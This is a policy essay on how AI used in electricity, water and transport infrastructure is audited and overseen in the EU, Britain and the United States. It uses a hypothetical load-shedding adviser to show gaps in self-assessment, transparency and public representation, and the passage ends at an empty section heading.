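# Independent oversight and auditing of AI in critical infrastructure, and the representation of the public

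## Critical infrastructure, the AI that runs in it, and what an audit is

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure would endanger life or disrupt society, such as electricity, water, transport and communications networks. The companies and public bodies that run these systems increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) day to day to forecast demand, sort alarms, plan repairs and sometimes switch equipment. Independent oversight of that AI means that people with no stake in the result examine how it performs and report what they find, often to a regulator, a public authority with legal power over the operator. The main questions are how to keep these examinations regular and honest, and whether the people who depend on the services should have seats on the bodies that oversee them.

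Governments define critical infrastructure differently. According to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, the US definition covers systems, networks and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would significantly harm national security, economic stability, public health or safety. This includes defence manufacturing as well as energy. OpenMined reports that 80 percent of American owners and operators are private, so companies make most of the decisions about whether to put an AI system in a control room.

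The operator is the organisation that runs the infrastructure and uses the AI (EU law calls it the deployer). The supplier is the company that builds or sells the AI system, or the model inside it (in EU law, the provider of the system). *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of electricity transmission and distribution, describes utilities that build their own models, utilities that buy tools with built-in models, and utilities that receive AI in a device such as a smart meter. An organisation can be both operator and supplier, as Dairyland Power Cooperative is, because it built a private language-model platform and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. Small utilities mostly buy their AI and often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed.

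An operator may therefore be responsible for a model that it did not build and cannot inspect. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, advises operators to agree with their suppliers on which AI features a product contains, a duty to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice, and the operator's own control over switching features off. The agencies presumably gave this advice because operators cannot take these terms for granted.

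### From forecasting to control

*AI assurance* (2026), a call for evidence issued in June by Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, lists eight kinds of work for which energy companies increasingly use AI: predicting demand, keeping the system in balance, planning networks, maintaining equipment, trading, pricing and running markets, helping customers (including vulnerable ones), and billing. The stakes differ widely, since a company can correct a wrong bill but cannot undo a winter night without heating. For oversight, it also helps to ask how far the AI's output gets in each use before a person checks it.

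Forecasting is the use of AI that affects infrastructure least directly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in use at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages about 90 percent of the state's electric load. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible consumers will draw. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. The main forecast averages the results of seven machine-learning models, and a separate neural network adds forecasts for some extreme weather. Staff plan around the forecasts, but a change in a forecast does not itself change anything on the grid.

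Other systems recommend an action, or at least tell staff where to look first. California's grid operator, CAISO, must decide when power lines and generators can go out of service for maintenance, which its *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes as a core function of the control room. Staff have traditionally read large volumes of outage reports by hand, often under time pressure. In the pilot that Stewart and colleagues describe, an AI assistant pulls the relevant terms from those reports, matches them with weather and equipment data, and summarises the likely effect on the grid. EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, offers a language-model tool that ranks control-room alarms and takes questions in plain English. GridMind, an experimental assistant from researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, runs analyses across several tools and proposes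 what the human operator should do.

Direct control is rarer. Entergy Louisiana uses AI on smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure, and the system can also reroute power automatically around a fault. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes, though these figures warrant some caution because they depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the system. CISA notes that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. But Stewart and colleagues found in 2025 that the industry was still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation. Verdantix's *Market Insight* likewise describes adoption as accelerating in forecasting and planning, while real-time autonomous control remains limited.

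The examples from water and roads are less specific. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that transport systems use AI to coordinate traffic flows and predict disruptions. At Charlotte Water, in North Carolina, employees worried about AI while managers looked for useful applications, so the utility drew up an AI framework with its staff. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* argues that the framework now needs an operational test, because software that works through a queue of tasks has not stopped until every task in the queue has.

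A person's approval gives less protection than the progression from forecast to control suggests. OATI, the software company that supplies the assistant in the Californian pilot, concedes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that "a single wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage". An engineer with an hour can check a recommendation against other evidence, but one with two minutes and forty alarms will probably follow it. The difference between advice and control is then mostly legal.

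### Growing dependence and the loss of manual fallback

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 3 December 2026, argues that American infrastructure is taking on AI faster than anyone is securing it. Operators rely on AI for core functions while some of the risks remain poorly understood. AI also depends on infrastructure, because its data centres need power, water and telecommunications. As AI gradually displaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in or reverse course, and the longer operators wait, the more a correction will cost. The paper cites the precedent of the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. They have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

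The precedent fits the first part of this argument better than the part about workers. Connecting a pumping station to the internet created a new hazard, but it did not by itself remove the people who knew how to run the pumps by hand. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI, by contrast, may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A forum essay, *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, describes how this happens: organisations rewrite procedures around AI dashboards, hire staff into jobs built around AI, and practise manual operation less often. The essay counts a fallback as real only if there are explicit triggers for handing control back to humans, a known person who can shut the AI off, a drilled procedure, and leaders who have watched their teams keep the system within limits without the AI. A line in a risk register promising that staff will "just switch to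 manual" does not meet this test. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) warns that if employers assume permanent automation is imminent, training and career pipelines could collapse, leaving whole sectors without the skilled people they need.

These arguments rest on mechanism, and a record of utilities that had tried and failed to return to manual operation would be stronger evidence. If Verdantix is right about the state of adoption, people still do most of the real-time switching, and most of the loss of skill has yet to happen. Testing the fallback to manual operation early is still worthwhile. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that AI built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures that fall outside its training assumptions. This makes the AI least reliable in the emergencies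 that staff have practised least.

### Why customers need someone else to look

Households cannot change their electricity wires or water pipes without moving house, whereas a bank customer who gets too many false fraud alerts can change banks. Where there is retail competition, households can choose their electricity retailer, but not the network company or the grid operator. ERCOT, for example, is the only grid operator for more than 27 million customers. An operator whose AI performs badly therefore loses few customers and largely escapes the usual commercial penalty for poor work. Customers also struggle to notice bad performance, because a power cut looks the same to them whether a fallen tree, a worn-out transformer or a bad recommendation in the control room caused it. The operator holds the records that would show the cause, so someone with access to those records and the skill to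 read them has to check on the customers' behalf.

### Audit, inspection, certification and monitoring

Ofgem uses "AI assurance" as an umbrella term and acknowledges that it has no single agreed definition. Its working description is measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria. The term covers several activities that people often confuse, and a fictional case in CISA's guidance helps to separate them. An operator wants an AI system that detects failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. False alarms must be rare, and success means 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs.

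Monitoring is continuous or frequent measurement of the system in use. Software logs every input and output with its time, and a statistical check flags predictions far outside the usual range. Monitoring produces readings but does not assess the system. In an inspection, an inspector visits the site on a particular day and checks specific things, such as whether the vibration sensors work and whether the off switch disconnects the AI. Certification is a formal statement that a product or an organisation conforms to a standard. One relevant standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certificate under it is evidence of orderly management but does not show whether a particular model predicts the failures of a particular generator.

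An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. Here the auditor would compare the promised 30 days and 25 percent with the logs and repair records, then report whether the system met both figures and, if not, why. Auditors depend on monitoring, because without logs they have little to examine. They also need to check the monitoring itself, since a dashboard can stay green for years if its threshold was badly chosen.

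An independent auditor has no stake in the result, did not build the system and does not depend on the operator's goodwill. Much current advice is less strict. CISA, for instance, tells operators to conduct regular security audits or to obtain proof that the AI vendor conducts them. A vendor's audit of its own product is not independent, though it can be competent.

### The layers of checking

AI at a large operator usually has several layers of oversight, starting with line managers. A control-room supervisor sees the AI at work every day and can react within minutes, but may also have chosen the system and want it to succeed. Compliance staff write the internal rules and check that others follow them. They do not run the equipment, but they answer to the same chief executive as the people who do. Internal auditors examine both groups and typically report to the board, which gives them some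 independence from management, but they are still company employees. An outside auditor works for another organisation, carries out audits at intervals, and relies largely on what the operator provides. The regulator can compel answers where the law allows it, but has many companies to watch and often sees only summaries.

At a small utility, one person may make up several of these layers. Stewart and colleagues observe that larger utilities have their own test facilities and more structured risk management, so the operators that depend most on a supplier's claims tend to be the least equipped to check them.

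Every layer also relies on records from the layers below it, and a fault in those records can pass all the way up. One example, from before AI was involved, is ERCOT's market data. A team there checks real-time market results for pricing anomalies, most of which come from erroneous input data. The team's rule-based method was slow and error-prone, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT was developing a machine-learning tool to find them faster. AI makes such faults harder to trace through the records because, as CISA notes, the reasons for a model's output can be difficult to determine. Ofgem's early conversations with the energy sector suggested that real-time monitoring of AI is limited and that there is no shared understanding of what evidence would be sufficient, and adding another auditor at the top does little to fix either problem.

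### A hypothetical disconnection adviser

A hypothetical example shows how the roles fit together. When power stations cannot meet demand, the frequency of the grid falls, and unless demand drops quickly, generators begin to disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage. Grid operators therefore order local network companies to shed load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their supply. Suppose that one such company, the operator, serves 800,000 homes and has always worked from a printed rota of neighbourhoods. It now buys an AI system from a software company, the supplier, to recommend which neighbourhoods to disconnect and for how long. Such a system is plausible, since ERCOT named load-shedding recommendations in 2025 as a possible use of language models in its operations.

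The disconnection adviser uses smart-meter readings, substation measurements, weather forecasts and a map of which circuit supplies each home. It also uses a list of hospitals and pumping stations, a register of residents who depend on medical equipment at home, and a history of earlier cuts. For each circuit *i*, it estimates the load *Lᵢ* that disconnection would remove and a harm score *hᵢ*. If the grid operator orders a reduction of *R* megawatts, the adviser looks for the set of circuits with the smallest total harm whose loads add up to at least *R*. A language model then writes a short on-screen explanation.

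Either estimate can be wrong. A circuit that should have removed 10 megawatts may remove only 6, because rooftop solar panels were already covering part of the neighbourhood's demand, and the engineer must then quickly find another 4. Errors in the harm score are harder to spot. For example, two circuits might each carry 10 megawatts. On the first, forty residents rely on medical equipment but only five have registered; on the second, fifteen rely on it and all have registered. With everything else equal, the adviser recommends cutting the first because fewer residents there are registered. The software has worked as designed, and the log shows no errors. In this example, the supplier's engineers also decided how much a second cut in the same week should count against a first, and the operator left that weight at the default.

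The adviser cannot open a switch. The shift engineer on duty approves, changes or rejects the list, and the company holds the engineer responsible for that decision. This follows CISA's principle that humans remain responsible for safety, and its warning that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. But the order may allow only ten minutes, and if nobody has practised with the printed rota for three years, the engineer can hardly reject the list in practice.

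Errors affect the residents first, leaving them with cold rooms, stopped lifts and medical devices running on battery. The operator may owe compensation or a penalty, depending on the country's law, and the supplier's liability depends largely on its contract with the operator. The forty residents on the first circuit are not parties to that contract, and most have never heard of the adviser.

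## Who supervises infrastructure AI in the European Union, Britain and the United States

Where the disconnection adviser runs determines whether anyone outside the company has to examine it. The European Union, Britain and the United States all lack a general law requiring an independent audit of how well such a system performs. All three let outside auditors or inspectors into infrastructure companies, but they examine cybersecurity, physical resilience or grid reliability, and treat the AI like any other software. The EU has gone furthest in writing binding rules for the AI itself, though those relevant here do not apply until December 2027.

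### The European Union: which systems count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Point 2 covers AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

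National market surveillance authorities, which already police product safety, enforce most of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the Act in July 2026, gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive authority over some systems. If the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a control-room assistant built on it, the AI Office supervises that supplier, with exceptions where a sector has its own supervisor. The national authority still supervises the utility that buys the assistant.

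Point 2 is a single sentence and leaves much open. The European Commission published its interpretation on 19 May 2026 in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The firm nevertheless expects national authorities to follow the Commission. *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, advises companies that classify a system differently to keep their reasons on file. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

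Under the draft, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if the AI is a safety component, it works in a listed sector, and a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity.

The draft interprets "safety component" narrowly. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against something that would injure people or damage property. It can do this by detecting dangerous situations or worn parts whose neglect would be dangerous, preventing or limiting harm, triggering a safe stop, or supervising another safety system. Software that only informs, organises or optimises does not count, nor does software used solely for cybersecurity. A backup system that would prevent the harm anyway also weighs against classification.

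Two months after the draft appeared, the Omnibus changed the legal definition it relies on. The Act had defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Union said this wording risked making too many systems high-risk. A system now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, *as the supplier determines it*, is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience do not meet this test. The amendment and the draft both favour a narrow definition, so the final guidelines will probably be no broader than the draft.

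The sector condition excludes much of what an ordinary reader would call critical infrastructure. Roads are the only transport network on the list, although AI in railway or aviation equipment may be high-risk under separate product rules. Oil and hydrogen are also not listed. Point 2 does not cover safety AI in nuclear energy production, because other law governs nuclear safety, but it could cover AI in the purely electrical parts of a nuclear plant.

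The third condition comes from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services against threats such as floods and sabotage. It gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. The same software can therefore be high-risk at a national grid company and unregulated at a municipal utility that no government has designated, even though the smaller utility is probably less able to check what it bought. The condition is also hard to apply, because the supplier must classify the system before selling it and a critical entity need not reveal that it is one. The European Commission says that suppliers can choose to build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that operators can demand compliance in their contracts without explaining why. Such contract demands work for an operator with bargaining power.

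### Two anomaly detectors, two classifications

The draft's examples for electricity include two AI systems that detect anomalies in data patterns while the grid is running. The first is used to monitor and support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures, and the European Commission classes it as high-risk. The second detects anomalies so that a human operator can check them. The Commission does not class this one as high-risk, because it "exists to enrich the decision-making process" and lacks a direct safety function. The Commission repeats both examples on its website for helping companies apply the Act.

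Both detectors read the same kind of data and send a message to the same kind of person. They differ only in the purpose the supplier states for each. The entry for the second detector begins by describing analysis that feeds future improvements, which suggests work done after the event, but it then describes live checking by the operator, so timing does not separate the two.

The draft's general rules make the distinction between the two detectors harder to defend. Under those rules, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, and a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by adding a person to the process. Yet the second detector is excluded from that class largely because a person checks its output. If a human check shows that the AI is not protecting anything directly, then the first detector should be excluded too, because it supports a human decision.

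A third example, a tool that warns the control centre of impending outages, has the same problem. The Commission leaves it outside the class partly because a wrong warning does not cause an outage. That is true of false alarms, but a missed warning is the more dangerous error when control-room staff have learned to wait for the tool's warnings. The Commission also concedes in the draft that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances, made for intervals as short as fifteen minutes, could affect grid stability and so disrupt supply. It still excludes the forecasting tool because it sees no direct link to harm.

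The draft's examples from other sectors don't follow an obvious scale of danger. It classes a water-pressure sensor and a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, which few people would dispute, but it does the same for a translation tool that helps a control centre talk to drivers. It excludes predictive maintenance for both roads and gas pipelines on the ground that other safeguards remain in place, although its own definition includes systems that detect worn parts.

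The hypothetical disconnection adviser could be classified either way. Like the first detector, it supports decisions about load distribution and shutdown, but its supplier could argue that the grid operator has already ordered the cut, that the adviser only optimises the choice of circuits, and that the printed rota is a backup. More fundamentally, the draft's test concerns the physical integrity of the network, and the adviser can keep every transformer intact while it recommends cutting power to a house with a ventilator in it.

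An operator cannot always rely on the supplier's label. Under Article 25 of the Act, an operator that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's legal duties. A utility that bought a detector to analyse events afterwards and then began using it to decide on shutdowns could take on those duties, though someone would first have to notice the change of use.

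### Self-assessment under Article 43

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs. An auditor could check whether most of these duties are met, but the Act does not require one for infrastructure.

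*Article 43* requires the supplier of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. For some products, EU law involves a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do these assessments. For every area on the Annex III list except biometrics, Article 43(2) instead prescribes "internal control". The supplier checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, confirms that its development process matches the documentation, and then signs a declaration of conformity. A supplier of biometric AI must use a notified body if it has not fully applied a recognised technical standard.

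The Omnibus amended Article 43, but the changes its recitals describe concern AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws and do not alter the self-assessment rule. If an infrastructure system is also part of such a product, the supplier follows the procedure for that product, which may involve a notified body. A stand-alone program like the disconnection adviser would not normally count as part of such a product.

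Self-assessment has some justification, because few notified bodies know both machine learning and power systems, and a queue for assessment could keep a useful safety tool out of service for months. The drafters evidently saw the choice as open to revision, since Article 43(6) lets the Commission require outside assessment of infrastructure AI without a new act of Parliament. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. There will be little evidence on how well internal control prevents harm until suppliers have worked under the rules for some time.

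The arrangement's weakness is that it relies repeatedly on the supplier's own word. The operator relies on the supplier's declaration, which is based on the supplier's review of its own paperwork. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which the supplier again carries out. If the system continues to learn in use, changes that the supplier planned and documented at the outset do not count as substantial modifications. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and investigate, but the Act does not require it to examine any particular system on a set schedule.

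### What the Act withholds from the public

For most high-risk systems, the Act gives outsiders three ways to see in. It withholds or weakens all three for critical infrastructure.

The first is a fundamental rights impact assessment. *Article 27*, in the European Commission's published text, requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to write one before they deploy a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm those groups, how humans will oversee it, and where people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority. The article expressly excludes systems in the infrastructure category, so electricity and water companies do not have to assess those systems. The operator of the disconnection adviser therefore has no duty under the Act to ask which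 residents the register of medical equipment misses, a question that would have exposed the adviser's main flaw.

Anyone can search most of the EU's database of high-risk systems. Article 49(5) sends infrastructure systems to national registers instead, and the Act does not require those registers to be public. Suppliers can exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but they must then enter it in the EU database. The Omnibus simplified these entries but still requires them. Read literally, the Act therefore puts an infrastructure system in the EU database only if its supplier has exempted it from the high-risk class.

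Finally, Article 86 gives anyone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to have the deployer explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Infrastructure is again an exception, so a resident who lost power for six hours on the adviser's recommendation could not use this article to find out why.

Security is a good reason to keep the register closed, since a searchable list of which grid runs which software would help an attacker. It is a much weaker reason to exempt infrastructure AI from the impact assessment, which goes to an authority and not to the public, or from giving one household an explanation after the event. Those two exceptions more likely rest on an assumption that infrastructure AI deals with pipes and cables while other high-risk AI deals with people. That assumption holds for a pressure sensor but not for software that ranks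 neighbourhoods by how much a power cut would hurt them.

The public still has some rights under the Act. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, with no exception for infrastructure, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches. Operators must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, though a network company could argue that opening a circuit is not a decision about the people it supplies. Residents who do not know that an AI system is advising the operator are unlikely to complain about it. The Act also creates an advisory forum with members from civil society, industry and academia, which advises the Commission and the member states' AI board on applying the law but does not review operators.

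### The postponement and systems already in use

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were both running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

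Under Article 111, a system that was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules began to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private network company that installs the disconnection adviser in the autumn of 2027 could therefore run it for years outside the rules. How often this happens will depend on what counts as a significant change. Suppliers replace language models often, so a strict reading would bring most such systems under the Act quite soon, while a lenient one might never do so.

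### Outside audits under the EU's security laws

European infrastructure operators face outside audits under two other laws. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers cybersecurity and puts energy, transport, water and digital infrastructure companies under national supervision. Authorities can carry out regular security audits of the companies it calls essential, which include every designated critical entity, or order audits by an independent body. They can also order an extra audit after a serious incident. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive lets authorities inspect premises and conduct or order audits of an operator's protection against physical threats. They can also require the operator to provide the results of an audit by an independent, qualified auditor whom it selects and pays. Digital infrastructure is largely exempt from these resilience duties because NIS2 covers it.

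Neither directive's audit rules mention AI. A NIS2 auditor who came across the disconnection adviser would ask who can alter the register of medical equipment, how the supplier delivers updates, and whether an intruder could reach the smart-meter data. The auditor would have no particular reason to ask whether the harm scores are accurate, even though a model can be wrong without anyone having tampered with it. The EU already has a legal basis, and a growing profession, for independent audits of the same operators it allows to run self-assessed AI. Adding AI performance to these audits would be a smaller step than building a new system of auditors, if the existing auditors could acquire the skills.

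The public has almost no part in either regime. Audit findings go to the authority, and the operator's customers normally learn of an audit only if the authority takes public action.

### Britain: guidance, a review and open questions

Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act and leaves AI to the existing regulator of each industry. Ofgem regulates energy under powers set by statute, mainly through the licences that network companies and energy suppliers must hold. Licence holders must meet their obligations whatever tools they use, so a company that wrongly cuts off a customer cannot use its software as an excuse. Water, telecommunications and rail have their own regulators, and Ofgem's work on AI does not bind them.

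Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025) was its first guidance on the subject. In the foreword, the chief executive, Jonathan Brearley, called guidance on good practice "proportionate today" and added that Ofgem had not ruled out going further. The second edition (2026) treats governance and risk management as more important because AI-enabled services are already reaching consumers and capabilities are advancing rapidly. It is still guidance, so ignoring it does not in itself break any rule, though a company that does so may find its decision hard to justify after an accident.

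Ofgem's June 2026 call for evidence on AI assurance comes closer to the question of audits, but it precedes any proposal. Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy, responded in August that companies should be able to justify each higher-impact use of AI. They should set out the expected benefits and who receives them, the alternatives and controls they considered, how harms are distributed, and what evidence would make them reconsider. This would have caught a problem in the disconnection adviser that a cybersecurity audit would miss, because a company that had to explain how harms are distributed could hardly have left the weight on repeated cuts at the supplier's default without a reason. But an outside auditor would still have to establish whether the company's explanation is true.

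Ofgem has also run an "AI Reg Lab" and published the findings in July 2026. According to *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a summary by the trade body the Association of Meter Operators, the lessons will inform Ofgem's future regulation and guidance. The association concluded from them that companies need clear accountability, effective governance and attention to what happens to consumers.

The government meanwhile commissioned a review of AI in the electricity networks from Lucy Yu, its AI Champion for Clean Energy. The terms of reference, *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), extended beyond forecasting tools to "the prospect of autonomous grids". Yu's *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) reported that by June the review had gathered more than 80 survey responses and 40 expert interviews and held four roundtables. Her final report, *The Grid We Need Now*, came out on 8 September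 2026.

The government's page for Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks* (2025) lists recommendations in four areas: moving the electricity system to AI-enabled, risk-based planning and operation, giving consumers tangible benefits from AI-driven flexibility, deploying proven AI faster, and establishing clear governance for increasing autonomy. The last matters most for oversight, and it would prepare for greater autonomy while people still control most real-time switching. Governance is easier to design at that stage, because a regulator can attach conditions before companies have rebuilt their control rooms around the software. The recommendations on speed create some pressure to deploy sooner, and they are compatible with the governance recommendation only if the governance is in place first.

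The evidence for speed comes mainly from forecasting. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) recounts one of the review's cases, in which the start-up Open Climate Fix combined weather forecasts, satellite images and live solar readings. This halved the solar forecasting errors of the National Energy System Operator, which runs Britain's electricity system, and saved £30 million a year in reserve costs. Staff can check such a forecast against the next day's sunshine, so the result gives little guidance on how far to trust software that acts on the grid by itself.

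The energy ministry opened another call for evidence on the day the review appeared, with its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026). The call, which closed on 6 November, asked among other things where government should act on standards and regulatory clarity. Britain has asked the energy industry about AI at least three times in 2026, and none of the three exercises has by itself placed a new duty on an operator.

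Britain, like the EU, has binding outside checks for cybersecurity. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the authorities responsible for essential services (Ofgem and the energy ministry for electricity and gas) can inspect an operator, appoint someone else to do it, or direct the operator to appoint an inspector they approve. Members of the public can answer consultations, complain to the energy ombudsman about their own treatment, and rely on Citizens Advice, the charity that serves as the statutory advocate for energy consumers. None of these routes lets a customer examine a particular AI system.

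### The United States: federal standards for the grid

No single American authority supervises infrastructure or the AI in it. Electricity transmission has the most developed arrangement. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent federal agency, oversees the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body that writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a subject, but it cannot write one itself. NERC delegates most of the checking to six regional organisations, whose auditors ask companies for evidence that they have met each requirement, test samples of that evidence and interview staff. Violations can lead to large fines. Even ERCOT, the Texas grid operator whose wholesale market is mostly outside FERC's control, must meet the reliability standards.

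This comes closer to a regular outside audit of operators than anything in the AI Act, but as of 2025 no NERC standard was specifically about AI. The existing standards apply to a system according to what it does. If AI software runs on a computer that matters to the grid, the cybersecurity standards govern who has access to it, how the company tests changes and how it manages risks from suppliers. Other standards require control-room operators to be trained and certified. An auditor can therefore check these safeguards without checking whether the AI's recommendations are right.

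The emergency operations standard illustrates this for the disconnection adviser. It requires companies to have plans for shedding load by hand quickly enough to deal with an emergency, and to minimise the overlap between the circuits they plan to cut and those that serve designated critical loads, such as hospitals. The auditor would look for the plan, the list of critical loads and evidence that staff could carry out the plan in time. While checking that evidence, the auditor might find that nobody had practised with the printed rota for three years. The auditor would probably not consider the forty residents with medical equipment, because private homes are seldom designated critical loads.

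A new standard on AI would take time. Drafting teams drawn largely from the industry write the text, which must then normally pass an industry ballot. This keeps standards workable, since the voters have to comply with them, and gives companies considerable influence over the rules they are audited against. Consumers have some seats in NERC's structure, but the general public takes part mainly by commenting when FERC considers a standard.

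### The states, and New York's inventory

NERC's authority mostly excludes local distribution, the wires that carry power to homes. State public utility commissions regulate these wires. They approve rates, investigate outages and hold hearings in which consumer advocates can take part. Most questions about the disconnection adviser would therefore be for a state commission to answer, but few commissions have yet considered such questions.

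On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, together with their AI policies and procedures. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission listed hallucinations, algorithmic bias, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" among its concerns, and said these could affect the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure. The order defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of human-defined objectives. The EU's distinction between protecting and optimising therefore makes no difference in New York, where both anomaly detectors and the disconnection adviser would go in the inventory.

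New York utilities must report their AI use twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said some of the technology had already benefited New Yorkers but warned that "any new tools come with risks". National Grid, one of the large utilities, said it would supply the inventory.

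Under the order, utilities describe themselves, although Utility Dive called this an audit in its headline. The commission will then compare their written procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance, without testing whether any model works. This is still a sensible place to start, because a regulator cannot decide which systems to audit until it knows which ones exist. The British and EU authorities have no equivalent list of the AI in their energy networks, and the AI Act's national registers will omit every system whose supplier considers it an optimiser.

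Other sectors have less supervision. American water systems above a modest size must assess their own risks and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. In 2023 the agency told state inspectors to include cybersecurity in their routine surveys of water systems, but withdrew the instruction within months after several states and water associations challenged it in court. Given that failure, the agency is unlikely to add machine learning to the surveys without help from Congress.

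### Voluntary federal guidance and Montana's law

The federal government's direct advice on infrastructure AI is voluntary. CISA's joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, imposes no duties and requires no audits. In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, published a concept note for an infrastructure "profile" of its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework covers governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and a profile adapts it to a particular setting. The profile will also be voluntary, but it could matter more in practice than that suggests, because audits need criteria and regulators such as New York's look to accepted frameworks for them.

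Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which mainly limits the state's power to restrict computing, also requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled wholly or partly by AI to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of NIST's framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard or something comparable. The Act does not require operators to hire an outside auditor. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to be able to shut off the AI's control and have people run the facility, but legislators removed that duty before passage.

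Replacing the shutdown duty with a policy requirement was bad for safety. An inspector can test a shutdown duty in an afternoon by asking staff to switch the AI off, whereas a policy can satisfy every listed framework even if the switch does not work. Disconnecting a controller abruptly can itself cause an accident, but requiring a safe handover would have addressed that risk. The Montana law might not cover the disconnection adviser at all, because the adviser only makes recommendations.

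### The three jurisdictions compared

| | Who has authority | Is an outside audit of the AI required? | Which outside checks exist | Role of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | National market surveillance authorities; the Commission's AI Office for some systems built on a supplier's own general-purpose model; separate national authorities for security and resilience | No. From 2 December 2027, suppliers of high-risk infrastructure AI assess themselves, unless product law involves a notified body | Authorities can order independent cybersecurity audits (NIS2) and resilience audits (Critical Entities Resilience Directive) | Complaints and collective actions. No impact assessment, entry in the EU database or right to an explanation for high-risk infrastructure AI |
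| **Britain** | The regulator of each industry; Ofgem for energy | No. Ofgem offers guidance and has called for evidence on assurance | Cybersecurity inspections under the 2018 regulations | Consultations, the ombudsman, and Citizens Advice as statutory advocate |
| **United States** | FERC, NERC and six regional organisations for the high-voltage grid; state commissions for local networks; other agencies for other sectors | No general requirement. New York reviews inventories and policies; Montana requires a policy where AI controls infrastructure | Regional auditors check mandatory grid standards, including cybersecurity. Water has no equivalent | Comments to FERC, some consumer seats at NERC, and state hearings with consumer advocates |

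## How an audit of a working AI system is carried out

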